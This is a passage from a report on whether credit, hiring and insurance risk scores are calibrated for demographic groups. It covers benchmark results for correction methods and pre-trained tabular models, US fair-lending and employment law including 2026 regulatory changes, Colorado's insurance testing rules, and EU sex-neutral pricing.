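| Mortgages, logistic regression | 10.1 | 8.7 | 4.0 |
| Mortgages, random forest | 8.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Mortgages, neural network | 9.2 | 7.1 | 7.6 |
| Cards, logistic regression | 5.6 | 6.0 | 4.9 |
| Cards, random forest | 5.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Cards, neural network | 6.1 | 5.9 | 4.9 |

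On the mortgage data, correcting the random forest's scores with a single curve gave nearly all of the improvement, which suggests that the scores were wrong in a similar way for most groups. Logistic regression gained much more from correction by group, so its errors probably differed between groups.

The small gains on the card data are less useful than they look, because accuracy fell. Hébert-Johnson's algorithm produced identical results for all six types of model, with an accuracy of 78.1%, about the same as predicting that nobody defaults. The uncorrected models in the table were about 82% accurate. This is probably because the benchmark allowed the algorithm to use all the training data for correction, in which case it started from a score of 50% for everyone instead of the original model's predictions. If so, the algorithm lowered worst-group error by giving up much of the model's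 ability to distinguish between borrowers. The neural network's result on the mortgage data seems to have the same cause. On that data, one of the newer methods reached 6.5 points without losing accuracy.

Choosing how much data to hold back involved a similar compromise. For the neural network on the mortgage data, worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the training data was used for correction, but accuracy was highest when only 10% was. Accuracy was about 2% lower at 40% than at 10%.

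Chance may also explain why there was so little to correct in the card data. The test set had 6,000 people, of whom about 45 were married and over 60. Even a perfect model would typically miss this group's default rate by about five percentage points, which is as large as most of the errors in the table.

Badly calibrated models improved much more. Naive Bayes, a simple method that often gives extreme probabilities, had a worst-group error of 13.7 points on the card data, which a single isotonic curve reduced to 5.7. On the mortgage data, its error fell from 16.5 points to 11.6 with a single curve and to 5.9 with Hébert-Johnson's algorithm. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying a single curve first and then checking the groups, which is sensible because a curve is easy to fit and needs no tuning.

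### Whether MCGrad's results carry over to lending

Tax and colleagues reported larger gains. They tested MCGrad on 11 datasets, including the five above, starting from a logistic regression on each. Across a very large number of groups formed by combining features, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average, compared with 10% for a single isotonic curve and 1% for Hébert-Johnson's algorithm. For the groups that Hansen and colleagues had listed, the reductions were 54%, 16% and 36% respectively.

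Tax and colleagues say this contradicts the earlier findings that a single curve often does nearly as well and that correction can reduce accuracy. The disagreement is small for lending. On the mortgage data, MCGrad lowered worst-group error from 4.7 to 3.7 points, and Hébert-Johnson's algorithm lowered it to 3.8. On the card data, the error stayed at 5.4 points with both methods. By Tax and colleagues' preferred measure, the largest group error on the card data was only 2.2 standard errors before correction, about what chance would produce across 13 groups. The largest gain, 93%, was on a census dataset with 3.2 million records.

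On the mortgage data, the logistic regression that Tax and colleagues fitted had a worst-group error of 4.7 points before any correction, less than half the 10.1 points that Hansen and colleagues found with the same dataset, groups and type of model. Differences in how the two teams prepared the data and fitted the model therefore affected this error about as much as the best correction did.

MCGrad also lowered the overall prediction loss on the mortgage data by 8%, but most of this improvement had little to do with groups. When the researchers gave the trees only the features related to group membership, worst-group error was slightly lower, at 3.6 points, but the loss fell by only 0.5%. The rest presumably came from patterns in the other features that logistic regression had missed, so a lender that already uses boosted trees would probably see a smaller improvement.

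The results at Meta suggest that such a lender might still gain something. One of the company's platforms already had 27 models in live use that combined boosted trees with Platt scaling, and MCGrad performed significantly better in online tests of 24 of them. On another platform, MCGrad lowered the expected calibration error of 86% of 120 models, with a median reduction of 54%.

However, it raised that error by at least 8% for the worst tenth of those models, and by at least 26% for the worst tenth in a second round of tests. Tax and colleagues examined some of the failures and attributed them mostly to mistakes by the models' users, such as training and testing on data from different populations. That mismatch is normal in lending, because lenders train on approved borrowers and apply the model to all applicants. The Meta results also describe each model's overall performance, not its errors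 for groups of people.

### Models pre-trained on other tables

Newer models, of which TabPFN is the best known, can predict default without being fitted to the lender's own data. Their developers pre-train them on many tables, most of them synthetic. The lender then gives the model records of past borrowers, including whether each one defaulted, along with records of new applicants, and the model predicts the applicants' outcomes.

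*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. TabPFN-3 ranked borrowers best, with an average AUC of 0.764, compared with 0.750 for CatBoost, the best boosted-tree method. Its advantage was larger in small samples. With 750 records, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700 and CatBoost had 0.677.

TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in all 14 datasets, by 1.4 percentage points on average. On average, TabICLv2, another pre-trained model, underpredicted by 0.7 points, CatBoost overpredicted by 1.3, and logistic regression was almost exactly right. A lender that only ranks applicants could ignore underprediction, but one that sets prices from the scores would undercharge.

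Baesens and colleagues suggest correcting miscalibration with Platt scaling or isotonic regression. A single curve fitted to the whole portfolio would correct calibration on average, but not necessarily within any group. They measured calibration for whole portfolios, not demographic groups, and left fairness to later research.

A simulation gives some reason for concern about small groups. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) tested TabPFN-3 on simulated data in which two large groups made up 90% of people and two small groups made up the rest. The model's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was only about 31% in the worst one. TabPFN-3 predicts by giving weight to past cases that it treats as similar. For a typical member of a large group, 97% of that weight went to people in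 the same group, compared with only 23% for a typical member of a small group.

Kim and colleagues then retrained 0.016% of the model's parameters to improve its worst predictions. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 23% to 56%, and it also improved on five real datasets. They measured whether yes-or-no predictions were right, which does not show whether the scores were calibrated. One version of their method could make calibration worse. It clusters people with the same outcome and gives extra weight to the cluster with the worst predictions. If that cluster consists of defaulters, the retrained model may overstate everyone's risk.

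Lenders could also describe a borrower's file in words and ask a language model for a probability of default. Hansen and colleagues tested a small language model, DistilBERT, on a different task, recognizing toxic online comments. Its worst-group error across comments that mentioned groups such as Muslims or Black people was 6.0 points. Hébert-Johnson's algorithm reduced this error to 4.3 points, and a single isotonic curve to 3.2. These figures do not measure how well a language model would predict default for any group of borrowers.

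A lender would need repayment records for each group to correct a language model's risk scores by group, as it would for any other model. It would also have to repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model. Baesens and colleagues make the same point about pre-trained models for tabular data.

### Outcomes, groups and decisions in the benchmarks

In Hansen's benchmark, correction by group helped well-calibrated models much only on the mortgage data, where the outcome to be predicted is the lender's decision. In this dataset, Texas lenders approved 67% of applications from Black applicants and 81% of those from Asian applicants in 2017. A model calibrated to these figures predicts what lenders did, so if some refusals were unjustified, correcting the scores by group would reproduce those refusals more closely.

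The card data record default, but they date from 2009 or earlier and come from one country. The groups combine sex, age, education and marital status, and none is defined by race. Everyone in the data already had a card, so the benchmark cannot show how well a correction would work for people the bank had refused. Hansen and colleagues repeated their experiments with a second list of groups and reached similar conclusions, but both lists contained only simple groups, each with at least 0.5% of the records.

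The benchmarks also evaluate only the scores, not how many people would get a loan, what they would pay or how much the lender would earn after a correction. A lender can check whether a correction would change any approvals by running past applications through its approval rule with the old and new scores.

The experiments also assume that the lender can use group membership when it scores an applicant. The lender must use the applicant's race to apply a separate curve for each race, or to shift predictions for racial groups with Hébert-Johnson's algorithm. A lender that is not allowed to use race can still run MCGrad on the features it may use, but this would reduce errors by race only to the extent that those features account for them.

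## United States law on lending and hiring

US law does not generally require lenders or employers to use scores that are calibrated for each group. Some rules require them to compare predictions with outcomes, and some let them defend a score by showing that it predicts well. The same laws mostly forbid correcting scores separately for each race or sex, which is the simplest way to fix miscalibration.

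| | Requires a check by group? | Does predictive accuracy help as a defence? | Forbids correction by race or sex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Only limits errors against applicants aged 62 or over, if the score uses age | Yes, if the court allows disparate-impact claims | Yes |
| Fair Housing Act | No | Yes | Yes |
| Title VII (employment) | Federal guidelines recommend one | Yes | Yes, expressly |
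| New York City's audit law | No, it compares selection rates | No | No |

### Validating a credit score

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of a protected trait, but it allows them to use age in a statistical scoring system that is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Regulation B, which implements the Act, sets four conditions for such a system. The developer must use data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy people who applied within a reasonable recent period, build the system to assess creditworthiness, and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must then revalidate it periodically and adjust it if it stops predicting well.

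The official commentary in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) suggests that a lender can revalidate a score by calculating the delinquency rate in each score interval. This is close to a reliability diagram for the whole portfolio. A lender could pass this check despite large errors for particular groups, as in the example of the 10,000 applicants. The commentary sets no schedule or maximum error. A score that leaves out age does not have to meet the four conditions.

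Regulation B comes closest to group calibration in its treatment of applicants aged 62 or over. A lender whose score uses age may not treat these applicants less favourably than its experience warrants, or less favourably than the younger age group it favours most. For example, if that younger group defaults at 8%, other facts being equal, the lender must score older applicants on their lower rate if they default at 6%, but must treat them as if they defaulted at 8% if they default at 10%. The score may therefore understate older applicants' risk because of their age, but not overstate it.

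Lenders have no such option for other traits. The commentary states that apart from age, "no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable". A lender that fitted separate curves for men and women, or for Black and White borrowers, would break this rule regardless of which group benefited.

Bank supervisors care about validation because a bad model can cause losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance that told banks to compare their models' predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance did not set a test by race or sex, so a bank could follow it by checking whole portfolios.

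### Predictive accuracy as a defence

Predictive accuracy entered discrimination law through employment cases. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers far more often than White workers, and the company had not shown that the requirements predicted job performance. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids such requirements even without an intent to discriminate. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court examined an employer's validation study in detail and found it inadequate.

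Disparate-impact cases now usually have three steps. The plaintiff shows that a specific practice burdens a protected group disproportionately. The defendant answers that the practice serves a legitimate need, for example because a lender's score predicts default. The plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

A lender can succeed at the second step with a score that is miscalibrated for a group, because a score can predict default in every group and still be too high for one of them. Calibration can matter more at the third step, because a lender whose score overstates a group's risk is refusing people it could profitably accept. A more accurate model might then reduce the disparity at no cost to the lender.

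The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court's 2015 *Inclusive Communities* decision allows disparate-impact claims under it. A plaintiff who shows a statistical disparity must also point to a policy that caused it.

In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a rule that would have made something like calibration a formal defence under the Fair Housing Act. A lender could have defended its model by showing that borrowers from a group defaulted at least as often as other borrowers. HUD reasoned that if the model were needlessly strict towards the group, members who got loans would default less often than others. A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule just before it took effect, and HUD restored its earlier standard in 2023.

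The proposed defence had a flaw, because one cannot infer a lender's cutoff from average default rates. Suppose that in group A, a lender approves equal numbers of people with default risks of 2% and 9%. In group B, it approves people with a 7% risk but refuses those with a 9% risk. Approved borrowers default at 5.5% in A and 7% in B, so the defence would seem to succeed even though the lender held group B to a stricter standard. Another weakness is that a score can be calibrated because the lender left out facts that would have identified good borrowers, as in the redlining example.

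### What the 2026 credit rule changed

Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", its name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB published its new rule on April 22, 2026. It took effect on July 21, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). It made three changes:

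| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | A neutral practice could be unlawful if it burdened a protected group more, unless it met a business need that a less harmful practice could not reasonably meet as well | Neutral criteria are unlawful only as proxies that a lender designs or applies with the intention of helping or harming people because of a protected trait |
| Discouraging applicants | The ban covered acts and practices as well as statements | The ban covers only words and images that the lender knows, or should know, would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait |
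| Special purpose credit programs | For-profit lenders could limit a program to people who shared a protected trait, such as race | For-profit lenders may not use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible, and need more evidence to use other protected traits |

The first change removed the federal regulation's main reason for a lender to look for a less discriminatory model. The old commentary's example was a minimum income requirement for an overdraft facility, which might exclude more women and minority applicants. The lender could probably keep the requirement if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. Under the new text, the lender does not need to show that relationship unless someone alleges intentional discrimination.

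The third change removed one of the few legal ways to consider group membership. Previously, a lender that believed its usual standards wrongly excluded a racial group could offer that group a separate "special purpose" program. Nonprofit programs and programs authorized by statute are exempt from the new ban on using race and sex. In August 2026, seven federal agencies also withdrew a 2022 statement that had encouraged lenders to create special purpose programs, according to the credit-union regulator NCUA (2026).

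#### Whether courts have to agree

The CFPB bases its argument on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which has no phrase about effects comparable to "otherwise adversely affect" in Title VII, the employment statute, or "otherwise make unavailable" in the Fair Housing Act. The CFPB also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims leads lenders to consider race when they design their policies, which the credit statute is meant to prevent.

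Opponents answer that the Fair Housing Act's section on mortgage lending has no such phrase either, yet the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it. They also cite a 1976 report in which a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, with *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB replies that the mortgage section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without disparate-impact liability, and that a committee report cannot override a statute's text.

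The similarity between the two lending provisions is the opponents' best argument, but the appraiser exemption is a real difference. The Supreme Court has never decided whether such claims exist for credit. Two federal appeals courts have recognized them with little analysis, and two others have assumed they exist. Borrowers can still bring these claims and ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading. But the statute protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. A borrower might therefore win the argument and still recover nothing for past loans.

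On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts, challenging all three of the rule's changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

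#### Other federal agencies

The CFPB acted after an April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability, and other agencies made similar changes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which supervises many state banks, announced in August 2025 that its examiners would look only for disparate treatment, according to OBA's *Disparate impact deleted from FDIC exam manual* (2025). On June 12, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination.

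The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can enforce the Act against lenders such as car dealers, followed on August 7. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* commits the agency to bringing no disparate-impact claims in any context, though it will still bring disparate-treatment claims under the Act. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the FTC also changed the compliance duties in three earlier settlements.

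Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026) lists HUD among the agencies that have rejected or retreated from disparate impact. But HUD cannot undo the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so mortgage applicants can still bring them. Credit-card applicants cannot sue under the Act because it covers only housing.

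### What states still enforce

The federal changes do not cancel state law, as the FTC acknowledges in its statement. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states that keep strict anti-discrimination rules. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 affirming that they would continue to enforce civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment.

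A lender that operates nationally may therefore still have to justify a score's effects in some states. The Mortgage Bankers Association, an industry group, has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

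### Hiring tests and the 1978 guidelines

In employment, disparate impact has a firmer basis because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. If a test disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a suitable alternative with less disparate impact.

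The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, explain how to validate a test, but their first step is to compare groups' selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. An employer with a group below that threshold should be ready to show that its test is valid. Like other comparisons of selection rates, the rule does not measure calibration.

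The Guidelines do address prediction by group in a separate passage on fairness. Under their definition, a test may unfairly deny opportunities to members of a group if that group characteristically scores lower than another and the difference in scores is "not reflected" in job performance. In the earlier hiring example, one group scored 1 standard deviation lower than another but performed only 0.4 standard deviations lower, which suggests the test is unfair to the lower-scoring group.

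The Guidelines then describe a different way to prove unfairness. An employer has to find out whether members of a group perform better or worse than their scores indicate, compared with other groups. This is essentially Cleary's test, and it can give the opposite answer. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.3, the employment test in that example overpredicts the lower-scoring group's performance. An employer could therefore cite the second passage to defend a test that looks unfair under the first.

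Employers should generally investigate a test's fairness if it has an adverse impact on a group that makes up a significant part of the labour market. This applies only where a study is technically feasible, which requires enough workers from each group. If not, they can usually keep using an otherwise valid test. A study may need ratings for over a thousand workers, so this exception covers most employers.

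The Guidelines are not law, and they may soon be rescinded. By October 2026, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, had sent the White House a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescission would remove the federal government's most explicit instructions for checking a hiring test by group, but employers would still have to justify tests under Title VII. The Justice Department has also questioned the statute itself. In a June 9 opinion that the FTC cites, it reasoned that the federal government cannot constitutionally coerce employers into decisions motivated by race.

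#### The ban on adjusting scores

The Guidelines let an employer respond to an unfair test by replacing it, revising it, or changing how it is used so that the chance of selection matches the chance of success. Since 1991, however, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

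Congress was reacting to within-group norming. The US Employment Service had ranked applicants on its aptitude test against others of the same racial or ethnic group, so a Black applicant and a White applicant who each did better than 70% of their own group received the same reported score. This method was meant to narrow differences in referrals to employers, but the ban also covers adjustments meant to make predictions more accurate. If a test underpredicts or overpredicts women's performance by four points, for example, the employer may not correct their scores by adding or subtracting four points.

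#### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has a narrower aim than the Guidelines. It requires employers that use software to substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions to get an independent audit each year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the software gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

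If 55% of men and 44% of women score above the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require data on job performance, so an employer can complete every audit without learning whether its scores are calibrated.

### When a lender may not correct the error it finds

Suppose a lender breaks even at a 10% risk of default, with the same gain and loss per loan as in the earlier examples. Among 900 applicants with a score of 12%, the 600 men would default at 14% and the 300 women at 8%. The score is right on average but four points too high for women. The lender refuses everyone, although each loan to a woman would earn $160 on average. Coots and colleagues found an error in this direction on a US loan platform. Lowering the women's scores to 8% would correct the error but make sex a variable in the score, which Regulation B forbids.

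#### Better information

The lender can look for a permitted fact that explains the difference. Suppose bank records show which applicants overdrew their accounts in the past year:

| | Women | Men | Default rate for each sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overdraft | 250 | 200 | 6% |
| Overdraft | 50 | 400 | 18% |

Men and women with the same overdraft record default equally often, so adding that record makes the score calibrated for both. The lender can then approve the 450 people without an overdraft and earn $144,000. The forbidden correction would have led it to approve the 300 women and earn $48,000. Real data rarely explain a gap between groups this fully. In the linked US credit records, for example, income histories explained little of the racial gap in repayment.

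A lender that adds overdrafts to its model because they predict default seems to face little legal risk under the new rule. The risk would be greater if the lender tried many variables and kept only those that raised approvals for women, because the commentary prohibits using neutral criteria as proxies with the intention of advantaging a group. Two lenders could therefore use the same model but face different legal risks because they chose it for different reasons.

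#### Choosing among models

Models with almost the same overall accuracy can make different errors for particular groups. A lender can measure those errors on past loans and choose the model with the smallest errors, without using anyone's race or sex to calculate a score. It can also use group data to fit a model that does not use those data when it scores applicants. Neither method guarantees calibration, because the information the model is permitted to use may not be enough.

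Searches for less discriminatory models often compare groups' approval rates rather than calibration. Suppose two models earn the lender the same profit. One approves 70% of group A and 50% of group B and correctly predicts both groups' default rates. The other approves 70% of group A and 60% of group B but understates group B's default rate by three percentage points. A search based on approval rates would select the second model, even though the first is better calibrated.

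The legal dispute is over whether choosing a model because of its effects on groups is disparate treatment. Supporters of these searches can argue that every applicant faces the same model and cutoff, and critics can answer that the lender still chose the model because of race or sex. The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because White candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Court ruled that this was disparate treatment because the city lacked strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that employers may consider how to design a fair test before giving it.

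By analogy with *Ricci*, comparing models before using any of them is easier to defend than replacing one after seeing which applicants it refused. But *Ricci* was an employment case, and its reasoning does not settle how courts should treat a lender that routinely updates its models. Searching for smaller prediction errors also seems easier to defend than searching for equal approval rates, because accurate predictions serve the lender's ordinary business.

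#### Checking without recorded race

A lender has to measure a model's errors by group before it can choose a better model, but outside mortgages, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race, except in self-tests of compliance. A lender can keep some self-test results confidential if it corrects the problems it finds. That privilege does not cover an analysis of existing loan files, so a rejected applicant might obtain a calibration study that inferred race from surnames and addresses and use it in court.

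Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating race to check their compliance. The CFPB declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it has no authority over other laws. The FTC criticizes the usual surname-and-address method for its high error rates for minorities. The criticism has some merit because the method can understate or overstate a group's error. Without the method, however, many lenders could not check calibration by race.

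The ban on correction by group can help or harm a disadvantaged group. The women in the loan example lose credit they would have repaid. But given the errors that researchers have found, correcting US credit scores by race would lower Black borrowers' scores, and correcting hiring tests would usually reduce Black applicants' chances of being hired. In these cases, the ban leaves in place errors that favor Black applicants at a given score.

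## Insurance regulation and European law

US insurance law comes closer to requiring calibration than US lending or hiring law does. In most states, an insurer's rates may not be "unfairly discriminatory", which usually means differences in price must reflect differences in expected cost. European law gives more weight to equal treatment. Since December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women the same premiums on new contracts, even if their claims differ.

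### Prices that match costs

US state laws on car and home insurance typically require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The first two conditions concern the overall level of prices, much as an overall calibration check concerns the overall level of predictions. The third concerns differences in price between customers. If young drivers cost an insurer $900 a year and older drivers cost $600, the insurer may charge young drivers 50% more but not twice as much.

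A regulator needs claims data to apply this standard. When Colorado's insurance regulator asked car insurers for data in 2025, the American Academy of Actuaries, a professional body, commented in *Feedback on the Template and Requested Data for the Colorado Data Call* (2025) that unfair discrimination "cannot be determined by analyzing premium independent from losses". A regulator therefore can't tell whether a higher average premium for one group is unfair without comparing it with the cost of that group's claims.

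The standard also restricts prices based on customers' willingness to pay. In a draft bulletin on "price optimization", the Colorado Division of Insurance (2015) objected to rating factors that estimate how much an insurer can raise a customer's premium before that customer looks for another insurer. If two drivers each have expected claims of $500 but the one who rarely compares prices pays $50 more, the extra $50 does not reflect a higher expected cost.

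However, regulators usually apply the standard to the factors an insurer uses, which often do not include membership in a protected group. For example, the insurer that charges everyone $500 has average claims of $485 in group A and $560 in group B. If it does not use group membership to set prices, regulators reviewing its rating factors would find no fault, and the transfer from A to B would continue.

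### Bans on particular factors

A ban on a factor applies even if the factor predicts cost. California, for example, does not let car insurers use a driver's sex or credit history. The federal Affordable Care Act bars insurers from using sex or health status to price individual health insurance and limits the premium for the oldest adults to three times the premium for the youngest.

Older adults' medical costs are closer to five times those of the youngest. Suppose an insurer covers equal numbers of both, at monthly costs of $1,000 and $200 per person. To break even within the three-to-one limit, it must charge the young at least $300 and the old at most $900. Young members then pay at least $100 more than their costs and older members at least $100 less, so the law requires premiums to be miscalibrated by age. Congress chose this subsidy to keep insurance affordable for older people.

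### Colorado's 2021 law

Colorado went further than other states by requiring insurers to test for unfair discrimination. *Senate Bill 21-169* (2021) bars insurers from using outside data, or models that use such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by traits such as race, religion, disability, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation. Outside data includes credit scores, purchasing habits and court records.

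Under the law's definition, such use is unfair discrimination if three things are true:

1. The data or model is correlated with a protected trait.
2. Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait.
3. The negative outcome exceeds its "reasonable correlation" to the insurance practice, including losses and underwriting costs.

The third condition is similar to group calibration. Group B's claims are about 15% higher than group A's, so a premium 15% higher would seem lawful, while one 25% higher might not be. The law does not specify how far the difference in premiums may exceed the difference in claims.

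The Colorado law also avoids a deterrent to testing that US lenders face, the risk that a rejected applicant will obtain a lender's calibration study and use it in court. Documents that an insurer gives the regulator under the law are confidential, and the regulator's copies are not admissible in private lawsuits.

#### The draft test for life insurers

The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx* set out a test for life insurance in 2023. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race using a version of the surname-and-address method that also includes first names. They would then compare Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with White applicants, and could control for age, sex, tobacco use, policy type and amount of cover.

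| Step | What the insurer compares | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | Approval rates | A statistically significant difference of at least 5 percentage points |
| Premiums | Premium per $1,000 of cover | A statistically significant difference, with a premium at least 5% above the average for all policies |
| Variables, if either earlier step finds a problem | The weight of each outside-data variable in a regression, with and without race | Any difference in the weight |

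If an insurer fails at the last step, the draft treats the variable, and any model that uses it, as unfairly discriminatory and requires the insurer to correct the problem immediately.

The test leaves out deaths and claims, so it does not measure calibration. Suppose the average premium is $2.00 per $1,000 of cover. One group pays $2.12, which matches its expected claims, and another pays $2.00, although its expected claims justify only $1.80. If the differences were statistically significant, only the first group's premium would lead to further tests.

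The threshold for statistical significance also favours small insurers. With 100 Black applicants, thousands of White applicants and an approval rate of about 80%, a gap of seven percentage points would usually not be significant. A large insurer with the same gap would have to continue to the variable test.

A more basic flaw in the variable test is that Colorado's draft applies it to the insurer's own decisions. The FTC's similar check for proxy effects in car insurance scores examined how well the scores predicted claims. If an insurer calculates premiums by formula and the regression reproduces that formula exactly, adding race to the regression cannot change any weight. The insurer passes even if its formula uses credit history partly as a proxy for race. If the regression only approximates the formula, the race variable may account for some of the error and shift a weight slightly.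 The insurer then fails, because the draft sets no minimum size for the shift. Using claims instead of premiums as the outcome would fix this, though life insurers may have to wait decades for enough death claims.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the aim of the draft but suggested changes to the test's design. The life insurance industry later proposed its own version, and the Academy (2024) commented on that as well.

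#### Car insurance

Car insurers get claims data much sooner, and Colorado's 2025 data request covered claims as well as premiums. The regulator could therefore compare claims with premiums by estimated race, which would be much closer to a calibration check.

Premiums and claims must be compared over the same period. The actuaries' comments give the example of a six-month policy issued on July 1, 2024, when the data end on July 31. If the premium is $600 and expected claims are $90 a month, comparing the full premium with one month's claims would make the customer appear heavily overcharged. A group with many recent customers would then look worse treated than a group with older policies. The actuaries also recommended comparing each type of cover separately and suggested that insurers provide the latitude and longitude of each address so that the regulator could add census data.

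#### Where the rules stand

Colorado has adopted rules on how insurers must manage these models, but it has not adopted the tests themselves. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) extended the management rules for life insurers to car and health insurers, effective October 15, 2025. Insurers must keep an inventory of outside data and models, monitor whether performance changes over time, and take responsibility for what their suppliers provide. Their boards must oversee this work. The required framework covers only race, although the statute lists many other traits.

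Insurers must also describe their quantitative tests in an annual report, but the regulator has suspended that duty until the state adopts testing rules. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, a bulletin reissued on June 10, 2026, five years after Colorado passed the law, confirmed that no such rules existed yet for life, car or health insurance.

### Other states' work on AI

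The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It reminds insurers that existing laws, including those on unfair discrimination, apply to decisions made with AI. The bulletin has effect only in states that adopt it, and the NAIC (2026) lists Alaska, Arkansas, Connecticut and Delaware among them.

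The commissioners have since worked on a set of questions for examining insurers, the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, which twelve states began testing in March 2026. Minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) record that some states used it in planned examinations and others as a separate questionnaire. The group hoped to adopt a final version at its autumn meeting. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law. It can help an examiner find out whether an insurer checks calibration by group, but it does not set a standard that insurers pass or fail.

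Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the commissioners broadened the pilot in September to include machine learning. The expansion matters for calibration because many pricing models are older statistical or machine-learning models rather than chatbots. The commissioners have also drafted a system for registering outside suppliers of data and models, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report* (2025). An insurer that buys a score often cannot see how the supplier built it.

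States are still adding their own rules. In November 2026, California's regulator asked insurers how they use AI and planned a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). In December, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, 2026).

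### Sex and insurance prices in Europe

A 2004 EU directive barred insurers from using sex to set individual premiums and benefits, but let member states make an exception where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. The consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law, and on March 1, 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception, effective December 21, 2012.

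The Court reasoned that the directive's purpose was equal treatment of men and women, and that an exception with no time limit worked against that purpose. It did not find that the statistics were wrong, and under its reasoning, better evidence that sex predicts claims would not have made the exception valid.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of December 2011, insurers may still collect data on sex and use it to estimate their total costs, as long as it does not change what an individual pays. They may also use facts correlated with sex if these are risk factors in their own right. For example, car insurers may use engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, but they may not use a driver's height or weight.

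#### Why the ban can require miscalibration

Suppose an insurer knows only the sex and annual mileage of 1,000 drivers and charges each mileage group its average claims:

| | Women | Men | Women's average claims | Men's average claims | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low mileage | 300 | 200 | $400 | $500 | $440 |
| High mileage | 200 | 300 | $700 | $800 | $760 |

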